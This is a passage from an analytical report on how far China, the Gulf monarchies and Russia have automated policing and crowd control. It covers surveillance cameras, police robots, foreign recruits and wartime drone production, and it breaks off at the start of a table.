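China has about 2 million police officers. Estimates usually put the People's Armed Police, the paramilitary force that deals with riots, at around half a million. China also has many auxiliary police, but there is no reliable national total. The government spends roughly 1.5 trillion yuan a year (about $210 billion) on what its budget calls public security, which includes courts and prisons.

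Buying one humanoid for each of those 2.5 million police and paramilitaries would cost China 1 trillion yuan, at 400,000 yuan each, the middle of MERICS's price range. Spread over ten years, that is about 7 percent of the public security budget, excluding repairs and operators' wages. The state could afford it. It might even accept a higher price than a factory owner would, because it would be buying obedience as well as labour.

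Building that many would take longer. TechNode reported a forecast of 60,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in 2026 and 500,000 a year by 2030. Making 2.5 million robots would take about 42 years at the 2026 rate and five years at the 2030 rate. Forecasts for such a young industry are unreliable, but China already makes industrial robots on the scale forecast for humanoids in 2030. It made 556,000 in 2025, according to MERICS.

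A government worried about defection would not need 2.5 million robots. Sheikh Hasina put 27,000 soldiers on the streets of Bangladesh. China shipped about 18,500 humanoids in six months by the lowest count, so the industry could supply Beijing with 27,000 within a year, and it has spare capacity. AGIBOT can build more than 100,000 robots a year, according to 叶, but shipped only about 8,400 in the first half of 2026. Zhan told the Shanghai Municipal Government's interviewer that the main bottleneck was finding commercially viable uses, not manufacturing. As a supply chain manager, he has reason to play down manufacturing limits, but the unused capacity supports his claim.

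Production therefore does not currently limit the automation of internal security in China. For routine enforcement, the country already makes all the cameras it needs. For crowd suppression, it can build very large numbers of drones to carry gas or weapons, but it cannot yet build machines that can keep control of a public square. Automating arrests is limited by what robots' hands and software can do. If a Chinese company solved that problem, production would become the limit, probably for several years nationwide and for much less time in the capital.

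## How much policing has China already handed to machines?

China's police use machines mainly to watch people, find them and warn them. Officers still do almost everything that involves physical contact. The fullest account of this automation is *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) by Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Weber describes systems already in use, others that are planned and one that is explicitly hypothetical, which are easy to confuse.

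### Cameras and phones

China has 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, according to Weber. The country also has more mobile phones than people. Police have put up small boxes that imitate phone masts, connect to every passing phone and record it, according to *How China's police used phones and faces to track protesters*, a New York Times report in Deccan Herald. Some forces also have large drone fleets. A police unit in Jiujiang reported in 2024 that it had more than 560 drones covering 4,200 square kilometres, according to *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

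All of this equipment is in use, but it does not always work smoothly. Cities bought from different companies, and police software is often incompatible with that of other departments in the same city. The political scientist Minxin Pei said in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) that face recognition fails when cameras are dirty, and that China is dusty. Local governments pay 85 percent of the domestic security budget and are short of money, so he expects them to cut technology spending first. Nobody outside the government knows how many of the 700 million cameras are clean, connected and running face recognition.

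### Command centres

Command centres bring the data together. The technology company Alibaba installed its City Brain in Hangzhou, a large eastern city, in 2016. According to Weber's *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025), the system can alert local police to a protest on the outskirts, show them where the nearest police cars are and suggest possible responses. Ryan and colleagues cite a 2020 police newspaper report that the Hangzhou system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In that case, the system was clearly assisting the police.

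Some centres also handle minor offences. In Hangzhou, a system called City Eye spots litter and unlicensed street vendors for the *chengguan*, the officers who enforce city bylaws, according to China Leadership Monitor. In a 2023 procurement document, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, sought software that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered and "intelligently enforce the law" on illegal parking, street vending and badly parked bicycles. Ryan and colleagues could not establish what this enforcement meant in practice, but suggest that the system might send fines to car owners electronically. The document also shows only what the town ordered, and the supplier may have delivered less.

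Some centres operate above the city level and cover several provinces. Weber reports that Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei (109 million people) share data with one another, as do Jiangsu, Shanghai and Zhejiang (174 million), which lets officials monitor a fifth of the population on two screens. When he wrote, a national centre was still planned, and news from Tibet still reached Beijing through layers of officials.

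Cameras appeal to China's leaders partly because local officials cannot tone down footage of a riot. The leaders have long kept several rival security agencies so that none controls what they hear, a form of coup-proofing. A direct feed gives them another source of information, but it also makes them depend on whoever runs it.

### Language models and software agents

In 2025, many local police bureaus announced that they had added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their systems. The bureau in Weiyuan County, in the poor western province of Gansu, said its platform could analyse suspects' routes and vehicle characteristics to help deploy officers. Weber writes that such models let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for, say, a person in a green hoodie, and can suggest where to patrol and how many officers to send.

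It is hard to tell how much the police use these tools, because a bureau gains prestige by announcing one even if its officers never use it. In December 2025, Ryan and colleagues judged that generative AI was still at a fairly early stage in city brains and the surveillance networks around them. Models have become much better and cheaper since then, so that judgement may be out of date.

Software agents carry out actions instead of only suggesting them. In March 2025 Lenovo launched what it calls an Urban Super Intelligent System and chose the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. A single "superagent" coordinates other agents, which exchange information about traffic, sales and passenger flows. The system can execute decisions, but people still set its goals and approve crucial decisions. Weber gives no example of the system acting against a protester.

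Weber does imagine one in a hypothetical scenario, where a police officer tells the superagent after a demonstration to make sure it does not happen again. The agents identify everyone who took part, block them from public transport for two days and keep their cars within set limits. They message friends and relatives to mark the protesters as people to avoid. Each protester must do community service and spend an hour a day with an AI that interrogates and indoctrinates them. Human officials step in only if something unusual happens. No Chinese city is known to run such a system. In his earlier essay, he also imagined agents cancelling a dissident's holiday trip, but expected police operators to confirm each action.

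Part of Weber's scenario has already happened in a cruder form. During the Covid pandemic, people in China needed a green code on their phones to move around. In June 2022, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes red for more than 1,300 customers of local banks that had frozen their savings, after some of the customers planned to protest there. Software did the blocking, but officials had picked the targets, and the city punished five officials after a public outcry. Stopping people from travelling is therefore the easier part. Weber's scenario adds a machine that works out whom to punish and how.

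### Robot traffic police in Hangzhou

The best-documented police robots in China direct traffic. On 1 May 2026 the Hangzhou traffic police put 15 of them to work at junctions in shopping districts and around West Lake, a tourist area. A local company, SUPCON Information, developed the model, the T2. It is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and moves on four wheels. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes its black police cap and reflective vest.

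According to Reuters' *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), the T2 robot uses cameras and radar to detect four offences: riding without a helmet, taking a passenger on an e-bike, stopping a vehicle across a road marking and crossing on foot at a red light. It also makes the standard police arm gestures in time with the traffic lights and answers questions about directions and parking. SUPCON says the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, moving between set positions, while officers monitor and dispatch them from a central platform.

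When the robot detects an offence, it tells the person to stop. If three reminders fail, it sends a record to the traffic police's warning centre. A human there decides what to do, according to The Next Web's *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. The robot cannot fine anyone or make an arrest, and a cyclist who ignores it can ride away.

SUPCON, which makes the robots and hopes to sell more of them, told Reuters that they had issued more than 170,000 warnings by August and had helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines by more than 40 percent. Reuters could not verify the figures, and the Hangzhou police did not respond to its questions. The 40 percent figure came without case counts or a comparison with junctions that had no robot. Riders may have put on helmets only near the robots, or ordinary police may have been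 stricter in the same months. The company also puts the robots' accuracy at over 95 percent. If that means up to one warning in twenty is wrong, as many as 8,500 may have gone to people who had broken no rule.

On 26 June People's Daily Online reported just over 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service, or about 39 an hour for each robot. Fifteen robots working the eight or nine hours a day that The Next Web reports would reach 647.7 hours in five days, so the newspaper may have been using a count from the May Day holiday. SUPCON's August total works out at only about 100 warnings a day for each robot, or 12 an hour over the same shift. The lower rate may mean that riders had learned to follow the rules, that there were fewer tourists, or that the robots spent many days in storage. The traffic police have not said how many of the robots' reports ended in a penalty, which would be the best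 measure of how much enforcement the robots do.

SUPCON says nearly 50 of the robots now work in about eight cities in three provinces, and it expects nearly 200 by the end of 2026. That would be only one robot for every 10,000 police officers in China.

### Other police robots

Police elsewhere are trying a wider range of machines, mostly in small numbers. In March 2025 the police in Binjiang, a district of Hangzhou, introduced a humanoid robot called Bin Xiaoxin, part of a network of drones, robot dogs and driverless cars. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes another humanoid, from DEEP Robotics, that patrolled set routes around a sports centre on 1 November and broadcast safety advice.

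The police in Wuxi, near Shanghai, have a "Smart Armor" robot squad with more than 20 types of robot dog for jobs such as bomb disposal, carrying supplies and guiding crowds, according to Beijing Review's *AI-empowered safety* (2026). The police plan to have the squad patrol housing estates on its own and report incidents to a command centre. An officer wearing augmented reality glasses would then see from the robot's viewpoint and control it from a distance. If the plan works, it would be a bigger step towards replacing enforcers than the Hangzhou pilot, because the officer would no longer have to be on the street. But Beijing Review, a state magazine, does not mention using the robots to restrain anyone.

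### Why the robots cannot fine or arrest anyone

Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment, as The Next Web notes. The Administrative Penalty Law (China Justice Observer translation, 2021) defines a penalty as the act of an administrative organ. Article 42 requires qualified officers, normally at least two, to impose it. Article 41 allows the authorities to use recordings from automatic cameras as evidence, but only after checking them.

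China's *Law of Administrative Compulsion* covers measures such as temporarily restricting a person's freedom. Under Articles 17 and 18, only qualified officers may carry out these measures, and at least two must do so together. A robot therefore could not legally hold a jaywalker by the arm. The police have a maxim for the same idea, which Weber translates as "digital assistants, not digital deciders."

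The rule is a weak barrier to automation. The Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts, so it could change the law whenever it wanted robots to do more. Officers who must check a recording may also barely look at it. Weber expects that most would come to click "confirm" without much thought if the system had always worked before. The human part of enforcing a parking fine could already be down to a few seconds, but an arrest still requires an officer to be there.

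### Pei's informants and Weber's robots

Pei argued in a 2024 Foreign Affairs essay that millions of informers and spies, more than cameras or AI, have allowed Beijing to suppress dissent. He estimates that there are as many as 15 million informers.

Most of them are ordinary people who report to local party bodies. Pei told Cheung that only about 3 percent of their information concerns dissidents, members of banned religious groups and other supposed enemies, while the rest is about trouble that may be developing in society. The police also run secret informants. A police record from Shaanxi province suggests that about 10 percent of these infiltrate gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 percent watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and half simply report what they hear. Local governments also divide neighbourhoods into "grids" of about 1,000 people, each with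 an attendant who patrols it and reports problems on a phone app. Covering the whole population would take about 1.4 million attendants.

Some of this work is easier to automate than Pei's argument implies. A camera can watch a railway station at least as well as an informant can. A language model reading messages could pick up some of what informants now overhear, though people who suspect their phones are monitored will discuss important things in person. Infiltrating a group such as an underground church seems much harder to automate.

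Weber accepts Pei's point that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, but replies that the party knows this too. Its surveillance system has been able to watch, listen and analyze but not act physically, and drones, driverless cars and humanoid robots are meant to give it that ability. He imagines a dissident whose self-driving car locks its doors and takes her to a police station, and predicts that robots will later arrest people.

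This is a plausible account of what the party wants, but as a forecast it depends on robot hands that no Chinese company has yet built. The robots would also replace only some of the people Pei describes. They might take over from the officers who visit people's homes, but not from the neighbours who tell the police which homes to visit.

### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in western China, killed at least ten people. Many Chinese blamed the Covid lockdown for trapping the victims, and within days crowds were protesting in cities across the country. Some called for Xi Jinping, China's leader, to resign.

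Neither the cameras nor the informants prevented the protests. Pei told Cheung that the system monitors known threats but cannot predict unknown ones. He added that the protests broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing. An automated system would have been running that day, but it would have avoided the delay only if the party had let it act without instructions, which the police maxim rules out.

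The technology was much better at finding people afterwards. One protester in Beijing wore a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket in bushes to lose the plainclothes officers who seemed to be following him. The police phoned him the next day because their equipment had detected his phone near the protest, Deccan Herald reported. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, though he had never told them where he lived. Pei told Cheung that a mask or aluminium foil can defeat this technology, which is true of each device, but a protester has to defeat all of them at once.

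People did nearly everything else in the crackdown. *After a Wave of Protests, China's Silent Crackdown* (Greitens, 2022) described police surrounding protest sites and checking phones for banned apps. NPR (2023) confirmed eight arrests. Police seized one of the eight, an editor, at her family's home in Changsha, far from Beijing.

So the protests support Weber's view of how police find people and Pei's view of what happens next. The one exception is another protester, who got only a ten-minute phone call in which an officer told him there would be no second chance. Weber suggests that AI agents could make such calls, and the technology to do this is ordinary by late 2026. The calls would probably still frighten people who believed that officers might come afterward.

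### The Kaifeng night rides

Two years later the authorities faced a crowd that had no grievance against them. In June 2024 four students in Zhengzhou rode shared bikes overnight to Kaifeng, more than 50 kilometres away, to eat soup dumplings. Others copied them, and officials encouraged the craze to attract tourists, according to Gan's *Tens of thousands of Chinese college students went cycling at night*. More than 17,000 students made the trip between 1 and 4 November. For the busiest nights that followed, China Digital Times estimates 100,000 or more riders, while VOA (2024) cites an estimate of 200,000. The riders blocked the main road between the cities.

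The authorities had been able to watch the rides for weeks, but they failed to decide in time how many cyclists were too many. Better cameras would not have helped with that decision, and informants would not have helped much either, since the students were posting their plans online.

The response combined machines and people. Police closed the bike lanes from 4 p.m. on Saturday 9 November until noon the next day, according to Global Times' *Traffic authorities in Zhengzhou and Kaifeng impose temporary traffic control* (2024). Three bike-sharing companies warned that their bikes would lock automatically if ridden outside set zones. Some colleges made students get a special permit to leave campus, according to Global Voices' *Influx of student bike riders from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng overwhelm Chinese authorities* (2024).

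The bike locks are the closest China has come to automated crowd control. They could stop tens of thousands of people at once without any officer confronting them. But they worked because the riders depended on rented bikes and were out for fun. Students with a political cause could have walked or ridden their own bikes.

### What the police want the robots for

Officials usually cite workload and safety as their reasons for using robots. Chen Sanchuan, a traffic police officer in Hangzhou, told People's Daily Online that the robots take over routine work so officers can concentrate on accidents and emergencies. Hua Shuhui, who runs the Wuxi police's data division, told a newspaper that robot dogs can enter high-risk areas in place of officers. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026) describes a remotely operated bomb disposal robot promoted on the same grounds at a police equipment fair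 in September 2026. Manufacturers also cite weather. The robotics company AiMOGA told Reuters that it sees a market in the Middle East, where traffic officers work in extreme heat.

Critics suspect other motives. In a study funded by the Human Rights Foundation, Ryan and colleagues argue that city brains put public services and social control in the same system, so a camera bought to spot rubbish can also spot a protest. Weber believes the party wants a surveillance state that needs very few people to run it. The Next Web offers the less sinister explanation that uniformed robots advertise a Chinese industry and collect the real-world data it lacks.

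The official reasons fit the Hangzhou robots well, since any police force might want help telling cyclists to wear helmets. They fit the crowd alarms in Pudong less well, because those detect gatherings rather than accidents or bombs. Officials would be unlikely to publicly admit doubting their own officers' loyalty, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Large purchases of armed or crowd-control robots for the People's Armed Police, which would have to face a mass protest, would be stronger evidence of such doubts.

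### How far China has got

In routine enforcement, machines already detect many minor offences and issue warnings without an officer. The law still requires a person to check the evidence before anyone is fined, though that check can be very brief.

For arrest, machines can often find a wanted person within minutes or hours, even one who has covered his face. Officers make every arrest.

China still relies on the police and the People's Armed Police to suppress crowds once they have gathered. Crowd alarms, drones that follow protesters, and software that can cancel a ticket or lock a bicycle help them, and can keep some people from reaching a protest.

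## Why might small, rich Gulf monarchies move early?

China can build the machines but has 1.4 billion people to police. The small monarchies on the Persian Gulf make far fewer machines but would also need far fewer. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain each have under two million citizens, and all but Bahrain are very rich. However, they can already hire foreigners to avoid relying on enforcers who might side with the crowd.

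### Few citizens and a lot of money

The newest population figures come from *GCC: Total population and percentage of nationals*, a table by GLMM, a research programme on Gulf migration. The GCC, or Gulf Cooperation Council, is the alliance of these four states with Saudi Arabia and Oman. GLMM found no current count of citizens for Qatar or the UAE, so the table below uses its estimates from 2022 for Qatar and 2020 for the UAE. The other population figures are for 2024. The values of the states' investment funds are approximate and date from 2025.

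| State | Residents (millions) | Citizens (millions) | State investment funds (billion dollars) | Fund assets per citizen (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 11.3 | 1.3 | 2,200 | 1,700,000 |
| Qatar | 3.1 | 0.35 | 550 | 1,600,000 |
| Kuwait | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1,000 | 640,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 35.3 | 19.6 | 950 | 48,000 |
| Bahrain | 1.6 | 0.74 | 18 | 24,000 |

Police have to watch all residents, but only citizens have a claim to a say in government. A foreigner who causes trouble can lose his residence permit and be deported within days. Because foreign residents need a valid permit to work, rent a flat or keep a bank account, much of the population is unusually easy to control through records.

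The Gulf states also have good data. Dubai, in the UAE, began linking its cameras to face recognition in 2018. During the 2022 football World Cup, Qatar monitored its eight stadiums from one control room connected to about 15,000 cameras. The UAE takes fingerprints and photographs for its identity cards, which foreign residents must also carry.

Legal limits in these monarchies are weak, so courts and legislatures would probably not stop a ruler who wanted robots to make arrests. Kuwait had the region's strongest parliament until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. The UAE's 2021 data protection law exempts government data and the security agencies.

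Saudi Arabia is equally free from legal restraint but fits the rest of the description less well. It has 15 times as many citizens as the UAE, about 25 times the territory, and much less money per citizen. It also has many young men who want government jobs, so replacing guards with machines would take wages away from families whose support the monarchy needs. The Saudi government could still automate security early in a few places, such as Riyadh or Mecca, where it already uses cameras and software to manage crowds of pilgrims.

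### Foreign recruits

The small monarchies have long filled the lower ranks of their forces with foreigners. Barany (2020), in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives these shares:

| State | Foreign share |
|---|---|
| Qatar | Up to 85 percent of the armed forces, leaving out officers and conscripts |
| UAE | At least 70 percent of enlisted men, from Oman and Yemen |
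| Kuwait | 25 to 50 percent of the regular armed forces in 2016, or nearer 80 percent of the lower ranks |
| Bahrain | 64 percent of staff at the National Security Agency in 2009 |

Governments publish no data on this, so Barany relied partly on more than 150 interviews between 2011 and 2019. The figures are rough, and most describe armies rather than police. Kuwait's lower range also includes the *bidun*, stateless people who are local rather than foreign. Saudi Arabia has a smaller share of foreigners than the other four because it has enough citizens to recruit.

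Barany writes that rulers like these foreign recruits because they are relatively cheap, rarely have political ambitions in the country, and have few social ties to the citizens they might have to fight. The government can dismiss them without upsetting voters' families or powerful tribes, and nobody in the country protests if they die. Foreigners rarely become officers, and Kuwait and Saudi Arabia each keep a National Guard for citizens only.

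### Bahrain, 2011

Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, but most Bahraini citizens are Shia. The monarchy has kept most Shia out of the army and recruited Sunnis from abroad, many of whom have received citizenship. *Demography and Bahrain's Unrest* (Al-Shehabi, 2011) cites estimates that 50,000 to 200,000 people have been naturalised this way, or a tenth to a third of all citizens.

On 14 February 2011, Bahrainis began protesting for political reform, encouraged by the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt. They occupied the Pearl Roundabout, a junction in the capital, Manama. Police stormed the camp before dawn on 17 February and killed four people. Soldiers fired on marchers the next day. The government then pulled its forces back, and the protesters returned in larger numbers. On 13 March they blocked roads in the financial district, and riot police failed to clear them.

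The next day about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police crossed the causeway from Saudi Arabia as part of a joint Gulf force. The king declared a state of emergency on 15 March. On 16 March Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout with tanks, helicopters and tear gas, and two days later the government demolished the monument at its centre. According to Barany, the government used mainly Pakistani personnel against the protesters during the uprising.

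The Saudi-led force mostly guarded important sites. A commission of inquiry appointed by the king found no evidence that these foreign units had violated human rights. It counted 35 deaths by mid-April, including five members of the security forces. The intervention still helped the government by freeing Bahrain's own forces to deal with the crowds. It probably also discouraged defection, since anyone who changed sides would have faced the Saudi army.

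Unlike Sheikh Hasina in Bangladesh, Bahrain's king had foreigners in his own forces and could also call on his neighbours' armies. But foreign recruitment may not fully explain why his forces stayed loyal. Sunni officers had a lot to lose if the Shia majority took power, and under Paine's theory, such an army would stay loyal whatever its soldiers' nationality.

The monarchy survived, but the opposition called the intervention an occupation. Al-Shehabi describes fights between local students and recently naturalised ones, and complaints from Sunni citizens that the newcomers were taking security jobs and moving into their neighbourhoods. Barany reports that Bahrain also dismissed and deported 180 Pakistani soldiers in March 2013 for breaking disciplinary rules.

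### Would machines replace the foreigners?

For now, foreign workers cost less than machines. Argaam's *Saudi workforce rises to 18.2M in Q2 2025* puts the average monthly wage in Saudi Arabia at 11,034 riyals for Saudis and 3,933 for foreigners, or about $35,000 and $12,600 a year. These averages cover all jobs, so they are only a rough guide to police pay. A Chinese humanoid robot priced at 400,000 yuan (about $56,000) costs nearly four and a half years of the average foreigner's wages, but 19 months of the average Saudi's.

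The comparison overstates the case for robots, because it leaves out running costs and no humanoid can yet do a whole officer's job. Still, it suggests that machines would save the most money where the enforcers are citizens, as in Saudi Arabia, but those are the jobs a ruler would find hardest to cut. Qatar or the UAE could replace foreign guards without putting any citizens out of work, but would save much less.

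Foreign recruits protect a monarchy well against an uprising of citizens, but less well against unrest among migrants. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the UAE are foreigners. A Pakistani guard is unlikely to have relatives in a Bahraini village, but he may have some in a Dubai labour camp. In July 2024 Bangladeshis in the UAE demonstrated against Sheikh Hasina's government, and an Emirati court sentenced 57 of them to prison, three for life, before the president pardoned them. Bangladeshi guards might have been reluctant to break up that protest. Using machines would avoid this problem unless their operators also sympathised with the protesters.

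Hiring foreigners or using machines does little to protect a ruler from the people in command. Gulf officers are nearly all citizens, and many senior ones belong to the ruling families. In 1995 Qatar's crown prince deposed his father, the emir, who was abroad. Replacing the lower ranks with robots would not have prevented that, and coup-proofing would still depend on which relatives controlled the robots.

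Machines have a clearer political advantage. They don't need citizenship, houses or school places, and they can stay in a depot between crises. Bahrain therefore has the strongest reason of the five to want them, but it has the smallest investment funds and would probably need Saudi or Emirati money to buy them in large numbers.

Because the Gulf monarchies recruit foreign soldiers, they need machines less urgently than a ruler who depends on conscripts from the general population. They would most likely use machines first for dull work such as patrols and guard posts, and keep the foreign soldiers in reserve to control crowds. They could then use both for years and fall back on the soldiers if the machines failed.

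### Dubai's robot police

In 2017 Dubai Police announced that robots would make up 25 percent of the force by 2030. Police Magazine's *Dubai Plans to Field Robot Police Officers by 2030* (2017) described the first one, a wheeled humanoid from the Spanish company PAL Robotics, as little more than a kiosk. People could use a touchscreen on the robot's torso to report crimes and pay traffic fines. The force also planned to open a police station without human employees by 2030.

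Dubai has largely achieved the second aim. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dubai Police Expands 24/7 Smart Services Via Automated Police Stations* reports that the emirate has 33 stations without staff on site, offering 32 services such as certificates, permits and accident reports. Anyone reporting a crime still talks to an officer by live video, so the stations replace front-desk staff but not investigators.

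The 25 percent target is much further away. Dubai Police have at least 15,000 staff, so a quarter of the force would mean roughly 4,000 robots. In September 2026 Gulf News reported that the force had deployed 36 "RPA robots" over the past year. RPA, or robotic process automation, is software that does repetitive office work, such as copying data from one program to another, so none of the 36 are physical robots.

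The mobile machines are vehicles and drones. In October 2025 Gulf Today reported that a self-driving patrol vehicle called DPR 02 was about to start work at Global Village, an outdoor shopping and entertainment park. Dubai Police developed it with Micropolis, a local robotics company. According to Ali, in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, an upgraded version can recognise wanted faces and number plates and detect thefts, street fights and people carrying blades. It then alerts the operations room so officers can act.

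The force also plans to use faster vehicles. Gulf News' *Dubai Police unveil AI patrols, smart security at ISNR 2026* describes the M01, a self-driving patrol vehicle with radar and all-round cameras, meant for surveillance and rapid response. The force's Drone Box system sends drones to incidents that a car can't reach quickly and streams data to the command centre, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mansoor bin Mohammed reviews Dubai Police's UASC operations*.

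None of these machines could stop a person determined to leave. A patrol vehicle might block a narrow path, and a drone could follow a suspect until officers arrived, but Dubai Police have described no way for either to hold anyone.

Dubai can afford humanoid police, but the robots can't do the job. At $56,000 each, 4,000 humanoids would cost about $224 million, roughly 0.01% of the UAE's investment funds. The force's newer plans are worded more cautiously. Emirates 24|7's *Dubai Police outline 10 emerging AI opportunities to shape policing by 2040* (2026) mentions autonomous patrols, but also "hybrid human-AI teams", which would keep officers involved.

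### American chips and Chinese drones

The main objection to expecting the Gulf monarchies to move early is that other countries could cut off their supplies. Their AI plans rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, which can't be exported without American permission. In November 2025 the US government authorised exports of up to 35,000 of these chips each to G42, an Abu Dhabi company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

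The United States has since made access easier for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule that took effect on 10 July, lets Emirati government agencies import advanced chips without a licence. Under a licence exception, they can also get some goods that the United States controls for crime-control reasons, a category that includes police equipment. Police forces are government agencies, so the rule removes one obstacle to automated policing.

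The permission does not cover state-owned companies in general, and American restrictions on particular uses and users still apply. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may also buy chips without a licence, but *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government acts. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. American pressure could also increase. Hancock reports that the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 gave members of Congress a new argument for stricter controls.

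As in China, an American chip ban would do little immediate harm to cameras or robots already in service. It would do more damage to plans for reading everyone's messages with large language models, which need data centres full of new chips. Robots and drones would gradually fail without spare parts, though perhaps not quickly enough to matter in a three-week crisis.

The United States might also choose not to use this power. It delayed a $53 million arms sale to Bahrain after the 2011 crackdown, but lifted its hold on aid to the Bahraini army in 2015, although Bahrain's government had made few political concessions. Gulf rulers could reasonably conclude that an ally with military bases in the region would tolerate a good deal of repression.

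Gulf monarchies can also buy from China. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) describes Chinese drones as cheaper, quicker to obtain and less restricted than the alternatives. But buying from both China and the United States is difficult. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had to promise to remove Chinese equipment to reassure Washington. If the Emirati police used many Chinese robots, the country could lose access to American chips.

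Local production makes the UAE somewhat less dependent on foreign suppliers. Micropolis makes patrol vehicles, and the state-owned arms company EDGE makes drones and missiles. Neither makes advanced chips, and no other Gulf state has such a developed industry. A ruler who distrusts foreign software would still have some reason to prefer foreign soldiers, because he can at least watch them, pay them and send them home.

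### The war with Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gave the Gulf monarchies a more immediate danger than their own populations, and rulers under missile attack will probably buy air defences before patrol robots. Nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the UAE in six months, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). *Gulf militaries rewrite procurement priorities* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the GCC states were reassessing their defence needs by November.

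The war has also strained budgets. The Hoover Institution's *Why America's Gulf Allies Are Rethinking Aid* reported in October that the unresolved conflict was putting pressure on Gulf states' foreign aid as well as their defences. The governments publish too little about police spending to show whether it has fallen. AI spending seems unaffected so far. *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* (Combs, 2026) quotes an Nvidia executive as saying that the region's plans "have not changed", although Nvidia sells the chips and so has a reason to sound optimistic.

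In other ways the war could speed up automation. It has increased demand for EDGE's drones, some of which engineers could adapt for police work. It has also improved the UAE's access to American technology. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) connects the July rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The most likely result is that the police get ground robots later and drones sooner.

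In September 2026 Sputnik Arabic, a Russian state outlet, reported that at an investment summit in Dubai, the UAE's National Guard and Dubai Police had displayed robots for securing borders and gatherings. A display at a trade event is weak evidence of what the robots can do, but it suggests that the Emirati authorities still want them for border and crowd security as well as traffic.

### How far the Gulf states have got

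Routine enforcement is the most automated of the three tasks, especially in Dubai. Cameras detect traffic offences, and owners can't renew a car's registration until they pay their fines. Unstaffed stations handle much of the paperwork, and the newest patrol vehicle can also spot minor offences. Bahrain has much less money to spend on such systems.

Arrests throughout the Gulf still depend on officers, but in Dubai machines can recognise a wanted person and send his location to the operations room.

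The monarchies rely on people, many of them foreign, to suppress crowds, and Bahrain has also relied on its neighbours' troops. The UAE has shown robots intended for use at gatherings, but no Gulf state is known to have used one to disperse a protest.

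## Can Russia use its wartime drone industry for policing at home?

Russia makes far more drones than the Gulf monarchies do, and its factories and crews have had nearly five years of war in Ukraine to improve them. The drones are good at finding and killing people, but most police work falls between the two, such as questioning and arresting people. Russia's police have gained much more from the cameras in Moscow's metro than from drones.

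### What the war has built

Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, said that the armed forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Officials have been vaguer about 2026. In July a deputy defence minister said deliveries to the troops had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026). The industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said Russia makes drones by the millions and has the capacity for tens of millions, according to the state broadcaster RT. Both men had reason to make the industry sound impressive.

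Most of these must be small drones, such as the quadcopters that crews fly into a target, because estimates for long-range strike drones are much lower. Those estimates come mainly from Ukraine, which has a reason to stress the threat when asking allies for air defences. Ukrainian military intelligence puts Russia's 2026 order at more than 100,000 long-range drones (Katola, 2026, *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*). In January, Ukraine's top commander said Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*).

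Leaked papers from Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, suggest a smaller industry. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a carbon fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of the main strike drone by 78 percent by 2029. That implies current output of only about 36,000 a year. The order for 100,000 may include decoys and other models, or Russia may not receive everything it ordered.

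The armed forces have also created a separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which became official in November 2025. Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) lists eight brigades whose place in the chain of command is known. Six belong to the military districts or the airborne forces, and two to the reserve of the supreme commander-in-chief, Putin. According to Sputnik's Serbian service, the defence ministry says it trained more than 8,000 drone operators in the first half of 2026.

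Russia's ground robot industry is newer than its drone industry. In July the defence ministry showed models for reconnaissance, assault and mine clearing, the newspaper Izvestia reported. Other robots carry supplies through areas where enemy drones make it too dangerous to walk, according to RT. The army expects to have all the robots it needs for evacuating the wounded by the end of 2026, FederalPress reported. Izvestia also described remotely operated robots that lay smoke screens for the chemical defence troops.

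### What carries over to a city

Small military drones and police drones use much the same motors, batteries, cameras and radio links, so a factory could switch from one to the other fairly easily. A crew that can follow a soldier through a ruined town can also follow a protester down a street. The table gives a rough idea of what the police could do with each kind of machine.

| Wartime machine | Likely police use | What it could not do |
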